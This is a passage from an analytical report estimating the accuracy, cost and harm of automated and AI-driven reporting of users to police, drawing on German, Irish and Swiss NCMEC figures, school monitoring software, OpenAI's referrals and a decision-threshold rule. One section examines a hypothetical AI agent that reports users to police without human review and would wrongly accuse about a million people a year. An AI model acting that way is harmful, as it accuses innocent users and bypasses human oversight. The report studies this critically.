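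| Change to the billion-user estimate | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 8,550 | 10,000 | 46% |
| One real case per million people | 855 | 10,000 | 8% |
| One real case per 10,000 people | 85,500 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Software finds 30% of real cases | 2,850 | 10,000 | 22% |
| Reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | 8,550 | 100,000 | 8% |
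| Software flags 1% of innocent users | 8,550 | 100,000 | 8% |
| Software flags one innocent user in 100,000 | 8,550 | 100 | 99% |
| No reviewers | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

The figure of 8% appears three times because the formula multiplies its inputs. The odds fall by a factor of ten whether real cases become ten times rarer, false flags ten times more common, or reviewers ten times more likely to uphold a false flag. Rarer cases leave the number of innocent people accused at 10,000, but the other two changes raise it to 100,000.

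Errors in several inputs also multiply. If one person in a million were a real case, the software found 30% of real cases, and reviewers upheld 10% of false flags, only about one report in 350 would be right. If one person in 10,000 were a real case and the software flagged one innocent user in 100,000, more than 99.8% of reports would be right. None of these values is absurd on its own.

Whether most reports are right depends mainly on the base rate and the false positive rates of the software and the reviewers, because each of these could plausibly be ten times higher or lower than assumed. A drop in sensitivity to 30% would only divide the odds that a report is right by three, but the system would then miss 7,150 of the 10,000 real cases.

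The most uncertain input is the share of innocent people flagged per year. For image matching alone, published false match rates per photo differ by a factor of about 20,000, and there is hardly any per-person evidence for models that judge new content. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* calls its false positive rate "extremely low" but gives no number. Reviewers' error rates on real queues of suspected crimes also seem to be unpublished.

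The base rate also depends on what a company screens for. It could look for violent language instead of planned attacks and raise the share of its reports that count as correct without making anyone safer.

### Reviewers' hours

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, which is also an assumption, the 1,009,000 flags would take about 168,000 hours a year. That would require 112 people, each reviewing for 1,500 hours a year. At $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assumed for moderators, the reviews would cost about $3.4 million. Each reviewer would read about 9,000 flags a year and find about 80 correct ones, roughly one every three working days. If every flag took an hour because the reviewer had to read months of conversation, the company would need about 670 reviewers and $20 million.

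Those sums are small for a company with a billion users, but they depend on the false positive rate per person. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 and each user wrote 10,000 messages a year. It would flag about 95 million innocent people, and the company would need more than 10,000 reviewers even at ten minutes per person. Reviewers who cleared 99% of those people would still pass on about 950,000 false reports, so fewer than 1% of the reports would be right. In this case, careful review only brings the system back to the level of the original software without review.

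Having too few reviewers also leads to missed cases. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who read tweets in the order software ranked them. With the numbers of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulated moderators prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in ChatGPT messages. A threat that waits in the queue until after the attack counts as a missed case, even if a reviewer later upholds the flag.

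### An agent that reports without a reviewer

An agent that reports by itself, with the same error rates as the software, would send about 1,009,000 reports a year, of which 9,000 would be right. The police would receive 54 times as many reports as they would from the system with reviewers, and would in effect become the reviewers. If they spent ten minutes on each report, the 168,000 hours of work would move from the company to the public. If checking a report meant visiting the person at home, the police also could not do it in private, as a company's staff can.

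To match the 46% that the system achieves with reviewers, the agent alone would have to report no more than about one innocent person in 95,000 a year. A second AI model could replace the reviewers, but it would need to clear 99% of the innocent people the agent accused, without sharing the agent's misunderstandings.

### Measurements that would replace the assumptions

| Assumed input | Value | Measurement that would replace it |
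| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | One billion people | A count of people rather than accounts |
| Base rate | One in 100,000 a year | Labels on a random sample of users' content |
| Software's sensitivity | 90% | The share it flags of cases that police found in other ways |
| Innocent users flagged | 0.1% a year | A year of screening without reporting, counted per person |
| Real cases that reviewers uphold | 95% | Known cases hidden in the queue |
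| False flags that reviewers uphold | 1% | Known innocent look-alikes hidden in the queue |
| Time per flag | Ten minutes | Reviewers' work records |

Random sampling is inefficient for rare conduct. If one user in 100,000 engages in it, a sample of a million users would contain only about ten cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a more efficient method for online platforms. Software samples risky-looking and widely seen content more often, and the calculation gives that content less weight to keep the estimate unbiased. If one kind of content is 100 times as likely to be drawn as another, each item of it counts for a hundredth as much. A language model then labels the sample, and people check the model against examples with known answers. For conduct as rare as one in 100,000, the model's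 errors could still outweigh the true cases in the estimate.

With a base rate, a company could also calculate the sensitivity of its whole system. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) divides the number of posts that a platform removes by the estimated number of violations on it. For police reports, the company would divide correct reports by real cases, which gives 8,550 / 10,000, or about 86%. It would have to leave out mistaken reports, because counting all 18,550 reports would give an impossible 186%. According to the paper, Facebook, YouTube and Snap were the only companies known in 2023 to publish how common violations were on their services. Tonneau and colleagues could estimate this for Twitter from outside the company because tweets were public, but outsiders can't do the same for private messages.

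Hidden test cases would measure the reviewers' error rate if the cases looked like ordinary flags. If reviewers upheld flags on ten of 1,000 innocent look-alikes, the estimated error rate would be 1%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With the other inputs unchanged, about 63% of reports would be right at the lower rate and about 32% at the higher one. Appeals are a weaker source, since guilty people may appeal too and some innocent people won't.

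The false-positive rate is the most important and least known input, and one of the easiest to measure. A developer could run its agent for a year on the phones of 100,000 volunteers, with reporting switched off. At the assumed rate of one in 1,000, the agent would wrongly flag about 100 of them, and at one in 100,000 it would wrongly flag about one. The developer could therefore distinguish a system whose reports are 46% right from one whose reports are 99% right, if the other inputs held. About one volunteer would be a real case, or fewer if offenders declined to take part, so nearly every flag would be an error and the developer would hardly need to investigate anyone. The volunteers would have to resemble ordinary users in language, age and habits, and write as freely as they would if no agent were reading.

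## Check the estimate against programmes that already report people

Companies have reported users over suspected child abuse images for many years, some schools now screen their pupils' writing, and OpenAI refers chats about violence to the police. These programmes' records provide a check on the estimate, but each programme counts something different.

### The predicted flood of errors

In 2023 the EU was negotiating a law that would require technology companies to look for child sexual abuse material and grooming. In an open letter, an international group of scientists warned that scanning the messages people in the EU exchange on just one app would generate "millions of errors every day". A second open letter, in May 2024, included a calculation based on the roughly 140 billion messages that WhatsApp users worldwide sent each day. If a detector scanned one message in 100 and wrongly flagged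 one in 1,000 of those, it would produce 1.4 million false flags a day.

The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, makes a similar calculation in *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024), using a lower error rate of 0.01%. At that rate, a billion messages would produce 100,000 extra alerts for people to review. The Internet Society argues that a scanning system is not technically feasible if it makes more errors than the police can process.

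The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child abuse, replied to the first letter in *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*. Its IT director asked what the scientists had based their number on and objected that they never said how many errors would be acceptable. He pointed out that speed cameras and airport scanners make errors too, and that their operators have procedures to protect the innocent. He wrote that critics had made the same argument as the scientists against PhotoDNA, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

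The multiplication is correct in both forecasts, but they use different error rates, and the right rate depends on the kind of detector. A rate of one in 1,000 is plausible for software that judges new pictures or messages. For copies of known images, Apple measured three false matches in 100 million photos, which would mean 30 in a billion rather than 100,000. The Internet Society itself expects more errors on new images than on known ones, and still more on grooming. PhotoDNA's record is therefore good evidence about matching known images but poor evidence about detecting new images or grooming, which the EU law would also have covered.

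The Canadian charity's experience comes from a different setting. Its Project Arachnid searches the public and dark web for known images and sends removal notices to the companies that host them, so a false match leads to a mistaken notice rather than a police visit to a user. The sites it searches probably also contain a far higher proportion of abuse images than private messages do, which raises the share of matches that are correct.

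Even if there were many false flags, outsiders would not have seen them, because they can count only reports, and company reviewers can dismiss false flags before anyone reports them. Germany received about 560 reports a day from the United States in 2024. At the same rate per resident, the whole EU would receive about 3,000 a day, and the police would find about 1,500 of them irrelevant to criminal law. Millions of errors a day have clearly not reached the police. But the scientists predicted the errors of software scanning everybody's messages, and companies have so far scanned only some services.

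### What became of 205,728 reports

NCMEC forwards reports about people outside the United States to the police in their countries, and Germany publishes more than most countries about what happens to those reports. Its federal police office, the BKA, received 205,728 of them in 2024, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025), a press release from the interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern). BKA staff check the reports for leads, which they pass to the responsible police force. They considered 106,353 of the reports relevant under German criminal law.

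heise online's *Sexual abuse*, an article by a German technology news site, adds the next step. Holger Münch, the president of the BKA, said that his office had forwarded about 16,000 cases from these reports to the authorities in the German states.

| Step in Germany, 2024 | Number | Share of all reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from NCMEC | 205,728 | 100% |
| Relevant under German criminal law | 106,353 | 52% |
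| Cases forwarded to the states | about 16,000 | 8% |

One case can combine many reports about the same person, so the figures do not show that only 8% of the reports were right. Münch also said that 75% of leads currently allow the police to identify a suspect. If that applies to the relevant reports, about 80,000 of them led to a suspect, or five for each case forwarded. If every case came from a single report, 85% of the relevant reports did not lead to a forwarded case. The truth is probably somewhere between these two estimates, but the published figures are not enough to determine where.

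They also do not show how many of the people reported were guilty. German police statistics count a case when the police hand it to prosecutors. The federal government (Bundesregierung) explained in *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament, that the published statistics on prosecutors and courts generally do not break down outcomes by offence. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, members of the far-right AfD party, asked in *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. There seems to be no published answer so far.

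Even when a scanner matches a picture correctly and the report is relevant, the person reported may be someone few people would call an offender. A 2024 change in the law allows prosecutors to drop cases of minor guilt again. The government said this might benefit, for example, a person whose phone automatically saved a picture from a group chat, or a parent who finds such a picture on a child's phone and forwards it to the school as a warning.

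Many suspects are also minors. *Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's commissioner against child sexual abuse, reports that police recorded 34,819 people suspected of offences involving child abuse images in 2025. Of these, 7,481 were children and 7,680 were adolescents, together 44%. These minors often film themselves or pass pictures on to friends without thinking. German law does not hold children under 14 criminally responsible, so a correct report could not have led to prosecution for about a fifth of all the suspects.

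### The several meanings of "false positive"

The other 99,375 German reports, or 48%, were not relevant under criminal law. Meister (2026) calls them false reports in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for netzpolitik.org, a German news site that campaigns for digital rights. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party quoted in the article, uses the same term and says these reports intrude on the privacy of minors in particular.

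The word "false" can cover quite different outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police receive 1,000 reports:

- 100 show harmless pictures that the software and the company's reviewers misjudged.
- 150 show pictures that break the company's rules or US law but are legal where the user lives.
- 200 repeat what the police already know from another report.
- 150 show illegal pictures but contain too little information to identify anyone.
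- 400 give the police something to act on.

A computer scientist testing the detector would count the first group and get 10%. A lawyer would add the second and get 25%, because the users in both groups committed no crime. A police officer who asks how many reports were useless would get 60%. If 20 users from the first group successfully appealed to the company, the company could truthfully publish a figure of 2%. All four might call their figure the false positive rate of the same programme.

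The lawyer's count matters most to someone who might be accused. Duplicates and thin reports waste police time, but they don't accuse an innocent person unless the original report did. The German figure of 48% is therefore an upper limit on the share of reports that accused innocent people under German law, assuming the BKA judged relevance correctly.

Irish figures separate some of these groups. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organization, obtained police data on the 4,192 referrals that Ireland received from NCMEC in 2020. Police had confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The other 2,869 were neither. A critic of the programme could therefore say that 80% of the referrals were wrong by counting every one that police had not confirmed, while a defender could say 11% by counting only the false positives.

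Swiss federal police have said that about 80% of the reports they receive are irrelevant to criminal law. The same large US companies, using much the same software, produce most of the reports that go to Germany, Ireland and Switzerland. That software is unlikely to be so much worse at judging Swiss pictures than German ones. Differences in the laws, the years and the way each police force sorts its reports probably explain most of the gap between Germany's 48% and Switzerland's 80%.

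Meta's figure of 0.12% comes from the company, and the Belgian researchers cited it as a false positive rate after appeals. That phrase suggests it is the share of Meta's decisions that the company reversed when users appealed. If so, it leaves out wrongly flagged users who lost their appeals and those who never appealed, perhaps because they didn't bother, were too embarrassed, or feared drawing more attention. If one wrongly flagged user in ten appealed successfully, the share of wrong decisions would be 1.2%.

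| Figure | What the numerator counts | What it is divided by | Use in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, three in 100 million | Innocent photos that matched | Photos tested | False positive rate per photo, before review |
| Meta, 0.12% | Probably decisions reversed on appeal | Probably all such decisions | Rough lower limit on the share of decisions that were wrong |
| Ireland, 11% | Referrals that police classed as false positives | Referrals received | Share of referrals that were wrong, by the police's definition |
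| Germany, 48% | Reports not relevant to criminal law | Reports received | Upper limit on the share of reports that were wrong |
| Switzerland, about 80% | Reports not relevant to criminal law | Reports received | Upper limit on the share of reports that were wrong |

Only the first row is a false positive rate as this estimate defines it, because only its denominator is the innocent material that the software examined. The other rows divide by flags or reports. Ireland's 11% is almost four million times Apple's three in 100 million, but that ratio doesn't measure how Irish reports compare with Apple's software.

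Meta could turn its figure into a false positive rate using its totals for items scanned and removed. Suppose a company scans ten billion innocent photos and removes a million. If 0.12% of the removals are wrong, that is 1,200 photos, or 12 in 100 million scanned. If the true share is ten times higher because most people don't appeal, it is 120 in 100 million.

The EU tried to get comparable data. From 2021, a temporary exemption from its privacy rules let companies scan messages voluntarily if they published the number of cases they found, the complaints from users, and the number and share of errors. The companies did not all count in the same way. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate.

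### Converting police figures into a rate per person

Dividing the number of wrong reports in the police figures by the population gives a false positive rate per person. Germany has about 83.5 million residents. The next table compares its figures for 2024 with the billion-user estimate, which assumed one real case per 100,000 people.

| | Billion-user estimate | Germany, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
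| Reports per million people | 19 | 2,460 |
| Share of reports that are right | 46% | 52%, if every relevant report is right |
| Wrong reports per million people | 10 | at most 1,190 |

The two shares are similar only by coincidence. Germany received about 130 times as many reports per person as the estimate produced, with far more right reports and far more wrong ones. A forecaster who compared only the shares would have thought the estimate was good.

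Much of the gap comes from the base rate. If there was one real offender in each of the 16,000 cases forwarded to the states, NCMEC's reports alone identified about one German resident in 5,200 that year. That is 19 times the estimate's base rate of one in 100,000, even without counting the offenders the reports missed. The billion-user estimate did not specify a crime, but its base rate is evidently too low for offences involving abuse images.

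The false positive rate is harder to estimate. If all 99,375 irrelevant reports concerned different innocent people, the companies and NCMEC together wrongly reported about one resident in 840. The real rate must be lower, since some reports were probably duplicates or contained too little information to assess. Ireland's 471 false positives, in a population of about five million, come to one resident in 10,600. The estimate assumed one in 100,000 after human review. The rates per resident would be somewhat higher per user, because not every resident uses a service that scans.

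Germany's 16,000 cases, about 190 per million residents, allow a rough revision of the estimate for this kind of conduct. With ten wrongly reported people per million, as in the billion-user estimate, 95% of the people reported would be real cases. The share would be 67% with the Irish rate of 94 per million and 14% with the German upper limit of 1,190. The first two values seem more plausible than the third, but the calculation mixes two countries and two years and treats every forwarded case as a real offender.

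It also allows a crude check on missed cases. In the surveys described earlier, 1.7% or 2.4% of German men said they had used abuse images. Among about 34 million adult men, that would be 580,000 to 820,000 people, and the 16,000 forwarded cases are 2% to 3% of that number. But many of those men would have had nothing for a scanner to find in 2024. If a tenth of them had such images then, the forwarded cases would equal between a fifth and just over a quarter of that smaller group. The share would be lower still because some of the 16,000 cases concerned women or minors. The billion-user estimate assumed that software and reviewers together would find 86% of real cases. Real programmes probably find far fewer, partly because people can use services that nobody scans.

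### After the EU exemption expired

The German figures come from a system that was voluntary for companies and lost part of its legal basis in 2026. The EU's privacy directive for electronic communications forbids monitoring messages without users' consent. The 2021 exemption from this rule was meant to last three years, and legislators extended it once. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted against another extension, and the exemption ended on April 3.

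The BKA had predicted a "drastic" decline in reports. The detectives' union BDK also warned that investigators would lose an effective source of leads, and asked for a law that would at least allow matching against known images. But Meister found that in June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States, just over half of them relevant to criminal law. The number had fallen slightly, but the BKA said that the number often fluctuates and that the agency could not yet see a connection with the end of the exemption.

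Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would keep scanning. They now rely on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. As of late June 2026, European Parliament president Roberta Metsola wanted to revive the exemption despite the vote.

Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. The figures support this only as long as the companies keep scanning and no court stops them. They can't show what would happen if scanning ended, because it didn't end. The more useful result for the estimate is that the share of relevant reports hardly changed from 2024 to 2026. This share seems to be a fairly stable feature of the programme, though its causes are still unclear.

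### Software that reads pupils' writing

Image matching is the oldest and most accurate kind of screening. School monitoring is a harder task and closer to what an on-device agent would do. Many US school districts pay for software that scans what pupils write in school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. One supplier, Gaggle, has its own staff check flagged material before it alerts the school.

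According to records the Associated Press obtained in 2025, Gaggle sent the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials decided that almost two thirds of them were not a problem, and more than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. The officials therefore judged about a third of the alerts to be right, after people at Gaggle had already reviewed them.

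The share resembles the 46% in the billion-user estimate, but the volume is again very different. Lawrence has roughly 10,000 pupils, so if each of the roughly 800 false alarms had concerned a different pupil, about one pupil in 12 would have had a false alarm within ten months. The billion-user estimate uses a rate of one innocent person in 100,000 a year after review. The alarms probably clustered on pupils who wrote a lot or chose dark subjects, so fewer than 800 pupils would have been affected, but working out how many fewer would require records that identify pupils.

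The Associated Press also reported on Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils. School police officers there said they had received almost 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and that 72 of these led to an involuntary psychiatric examination. Per pupil and year, Lawrence had more than 100 times as many alerts as Polk County, although both districts used the same company. The most likely explanation is that the officers counted only alerts serious enough to reach them, while the Lawrence records included everything. Without knowing which alerts were counted, a reader could use Gaggle's record to support either a very high or a very low alert rate.

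The two outcomes also measure different things. A closed alert means a school official decided that nothing was wrong. An involuntary examination means someone thought the pupil was in danger, though a doctor may have disagreed soon afterwards. Neither count includes pupils who were in danger but never triggered an alert.

A school may reasonably accept many false alarms if the usual response is a conversation with a counselor. The same error rate would be much worse if every alert went to the police, as some do. The Associated Press reported that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was arrested over a joke in a school chat.

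### OpenAI's police referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, the only count published by a large chatbot company that concerns violence rather than child abuse. It did not publish a baseline or the outcomes of the referrals.

The figure still limits how high the rate of false reports could be. At the same pace, OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year, or one per million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025. Even if every referral had been a mistake, the rate of false reports per user would be about a tenth of what the billion-user estimate assumed. OpenAI seems to refer people only in extreme cases. In the first half of 2026, its reports to NCMEC were about 300 times as frequent as these referrals.

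A small number of referrals also limits how many real cases the company can have caught. The invented population used earlier had 50 serious attackers per million people a year, which would be 40,000 among 800 million users. If all 800 referrals had concerned future attackers, OpenAI would have reported 2% of the 40,000. Most attackers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so the company couldn't have found them with any reporting threshold. Among those who did mention their plans, it could have found anywhere from almost none to almost all.

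The count does not show whether the referrals were right. OpenAI wrote that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, according to Rijo, was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who, over two months, had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that investigators received only what the man had typed, not ChatGPT's answers.

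The company chose these two examples, so we can't tell how typical they are. The Brazilian case also shows how hard it would be to classify a referral. It led to an arrest, which a company might count as a success, but a court could still acquit the man. As with other threats, the verdict would not show whether he would have attacked anyone.

The safety reports that OpenAI plans to publish from 2027 may not fill the gap. OpenAI promises "relevant data" in its announcement but, according to Rijo, does not commit to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. To learn how many referrals were mistaken, OpenAI would have to ask the police forces that received them. In Germany, where the BKA handles every report centrally, the government could not tell parliament the outcomes of the resulting cases. OpenAI would be asking forces in many countries, and some may never answer.

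## Weigh false accusations against missed cases and set the reporting threshold

To decide when to call the police, a company has to know how many reports would be right and also compare the harm of reporting innocent people with the harm of missing real cases. If one flagged user in 50 is a real case, reporting all 50 sends officers to 49 innocent people, and reporting none misses the one offender.

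### What a false report costs

Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* documented two false reports in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them and a reviewer upheld the flag. Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, years of family photos and, because Google was also his mobile provider, his phone number.

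Google also reported him to NCMEC. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, messages, photos and location history and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked, and he learned of the investigation from a letter ten months after he took the photos. He sent Google the police finding, but the company refused to restore his account. A father in Houston had a similar experience after photographing his son for a pediatrician. The police cleared him when he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he did not get his account back either. Neither police force brought charges, so a count of wrongful arrests or convictions would leave out the harm to both men.

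In 2025 the BBC reported on Instagram users whom Meta had banned for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had banned them wrongly, and Meta restored several accounts after the BBC asked about them. Users described losing sleep and feeling isolated. Nobody can calculate an error rate from complaints to journalists. A ban is separate from a police report, but US law requires companies to send NCMEC any apparent child abuse material they find, so the same mistake can lead to both.

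Operation Ore, a British investigation of the early 2000s, had far worse consequences. US authorities had passed on the card details of people listed as customers of Landslide, a Texas company that sold access to pornographic websites, some of which contained child abuse images. British police identified about 7,250 suspects, searched 4,283 homes and arrested 3,744 people. Courts convicted 1,451, and police cautioned another 493. An estimated 33 suspects killed themselves.

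The journalist Duncan Campbell later examined Landslide's records and reported, in *Operation Ore flawed by fraud* (2007), that criminals had bought subscriptions with stolen card details, so some people on the list had never visited the sites. The number of such people is still disputed. In 2010 the Court of Appeal rejected the appeal of a convicted man who argued that a fraudster had used his card. The fraud victims were correctly matched to the list, because their card numbers were on it, but the match led to a mistake about who had paid, much as a planted picture leads to a mistake about who put it there.

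The 33 deaths are about one for every 220 suspects. Six or seven suicides would have been expected among 7,250 British men over five years at the rate of the time, roughly 18 per 100,000 a year. Some of the suspects who died were guilty, and no published figure gives the number who were innocent.

Better evidence comes from Denmark, where registers cover the whole population. Webb and colleagues (2011), in *National Study of Suicide in All People With a Criminal Justice History*, compared more than 27,000 people who had died by suicide with living people of the same age and sex. People who had been in contact with the criminal justice system had a higher risk of suicide, even if no court had found them guilty, and the risk was especially high soon after the contact. The researchers adjusted for mental illness and social circumstances, but people in trouble with the police often have other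 troubles that such adjustments don't fully account for. The study therefore supports a link between contact and suicide, but it doesn't show how much of the added risk an investigation causes.

False reports also use up police time. For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford University interviewed dozens of people who handle reports to NCMEC. Officers said they received too many low-quality reports to pick out the urgent ones. Some reports lack basic information, and US police may need a warrant to open a file if the company has not stated that one of its staff looked at it. Sorting a report can take much less time than searching a home. At ten minutes each, sorting the 99,375 reports that German police found irrelevant in 2024 would have taken about 16,600 hours, or about a year's work for 11 people. A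 single home search can occupy several officers for a day and a forensic laboratory for much longer.

### What a missed case costs

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, before dying by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

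When OpenAI banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, its reviewers decided not to tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary put it in the letter to Canada's AI minister. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", and that the family of a seriously injured girl has sued OpenAI for negligence.

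OpenAI then committed to looser criteria, but it had apparently begun revising them earlier. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that the company had started working on them with outside experts "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. In the letter, O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to refer this account in time.

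The expected harm from missing this case is less than eight deaths, because a referral might not have prevented them. The police would have had eight months to act, but the person had not yet committed an attack, and it is unclear what the police could lawfully have done. If they had a one-in-ten chance of preventing the attack, the referral would have saved 0.8 lives on average.

In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook the other accounts. In June 2025 the reviewers did not know that this user would kill anyone, and OpenAI has not said how many users wrote similar things and then did nothing violent. Referring all of them would have been an easy decision if there were ten, but a hard one if there were 10,000.

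### The decision rule

Let P be the probability that a flagged person is a real case, B the benefit of a true report and C the cost of a false one, both compared with not reporting. The expected value of a report is P·B − (1 − P)·C. This is positive when

**P > C / (B + C)**

Pauker and Kassirer derived the rule in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975) for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The benefit of a true report (B) and the harm of a false one (C) can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both, because only their ratio matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a true report does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, the threshold is 1%. William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. If that means C is ten times B, the threshold is 91%.

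The rule also limits the false positive index, the number of innocent people reported for each real case. A group of similar reports does more good than harm as long as its index is below B / C.

#### Two values and two actions

Suppose a police visit to someone who would otherwise commit a murder prevents it one time in ten. Someone who pictures a wrongful visit as armed officers, lost jobs and suicides like those in Operation Ore might consider a murder 100 times as bad, which makes B 10 times C. Someone who pictures an awkward conversation on the doorstep might consider a murder 10,000 times as bad, which makes B 1,000 times C.

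The company could offer help instead, for example by having a trained counselor contact the user. If an unneeded offer does a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful visit, and offers prevent a tenth as many murders as visits do, the ratio of B to C is ten times as high for an offer as for a visit.

| Action | Threshold if a murder is 100 times as bad as a wrongful visit | Threshold if it is 10,000 times as bad |
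| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer of help rather than nothing | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Police visit rather than nothing | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Police visit rather than an offer of help | 9.9% | 0.11% |

The last row compares the extra good a visit does with the extra harm, and it is the row that matters when both actions are available. For a flagged user with a 2% chance of being a real case, the first person would offer help and the second would send the police, even if they agreed completely about the facts.

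In the billion-user estimate, 46% of reports were right after human review, which is enough for a police visit under either set of values. Without review, only 0.9% were right. The first person would not want unreviewed reports to trigger even a counselor's call, though a helpline number in the agent's next reply would burden a wrongly flagged user so little that the threshold would hardly matter. The second person would accept police visits to a million innocent people a year for the sake of 9,000 real cases. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably doesn't hold the second set of values, at least not at that scale.

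The rule applies to each kind of report separately, and an average can hide a bad kind. Suppose a company reports 1,000 people a year and 300 of them are real cases. It then loosens its criteria and adds 9,000 reports, of which 90 are right. Now 3.9% of all reports are right, but the decision to loosen should depend on the added reports, of which only 1% are right. Under the first set of values, the original reports did more good than harm, but the added ones make the whole programme do more harm than good.

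#### A check that counts only deaths

The two sets of values are invented, but the deaths in Operation Ore allow a rough check. Suppose a falsely reported user has the same risk of suicide as suspects in that investigation, one in 220, and a true report has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a murder. Counting deaths alone, the threshold is (1/220) / (1/10 + 1/220), or about 4%. If the attack would have killed eight people, as in Tumbler Ridge, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, or one real case in roughly 180 reports.

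Both results lie between the invented values of 9.1% and 0.1%. They leave out the injuries that follow missed cases and the lost jobs, lost accounts and broken families that follow false accusations. The suicide risk also comes from people suspected of child abuse offences, who face unusual shame. Someone suspected of making a threat may be at lower risk, which would lower the threshold.

#### What the police do with a report

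A company's reporting threshold depends on how the police respond to reports, which the company doesn't control. Suppose that in one country every report leads to a visit, while in another one report in five leads to weeks in custody and the rest lead to a visit. Suppose also that wrongful custody is 50 times as bad as a wrongful visit, and that custody prevents three times as many murders as a visit. Under the first set of values, custody is justified only above a probability of 62.5%. The company's reporting threshold rises from 9.1% in the first country to about 44% in the second, where C and B are averages over visits and custody. Under the second set of values, it rises only from 0.1% to 0.8%.

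A single worldwide criterion, such as "imminent and credible risk", therefore can't be right everywhere, because police responses differ from place to place. *Student arrested for ChatGPT threat at Southwestern Middle* (Gülen, 2025) describes the arrest of a 13-year-old in Florida who had used a school device to ask ChatGPT about harming a classmate. School monitoring software had alerted the police.

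### The cases of 2026

Responses varied widely across five police cases from 2026. In four of them, an AI company made the report. In the French case, US investigators detected the exchange and told the French authorities, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*.

| Place | What the user wrote | Police response | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
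| San Francisco | He had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | No arrest as of September 4 | User says he was joking |
| Lee County, Florida | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun | Arrest at home | Felony charge |
| Espírito Santo, Brazil | Plans to kill his eight-year-old son | Arrest and 54 days in custody | No charges, electronic tag |
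| Strasbourg, France | How to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent | Arrest by RAID, a police tactical unit | No weapon found, case dropped |
| Florida | He would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month | Arrest | Eight years' probation |

Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* covers the last case, in which the user had also described a detailed plan and the places his ex-girlfriend went. This case is the clearest success for reporting among the five, although his sentence does not show that he would have killed her. Prosecutors in Strasbourg dropped their case because the man had only asked an AI questions. The prosecutor also mentioned the man's earlier psychiatric problems, so in retrospect offering help looks like the better action.

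#### The San Francisco user who said he was joking

Suppose that one in 50 people who write such a message to a chatbot would attack someone (an invented figure). At 2%, the first set of values favors offering help and the second favors reporting. The man's explanation that he was joking hardly changes the probability, because someone who had meant it would say the same once the police were involved.

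The way Anthropic reported him is easier to criticize. It called the police almost four days after the message, and a warning that late does little good if the danger is immediate. The news site Common Dreams writes that the company told police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but gave them no transcripts. Without the transcripts, officers could not judge for themselves how serious he was.

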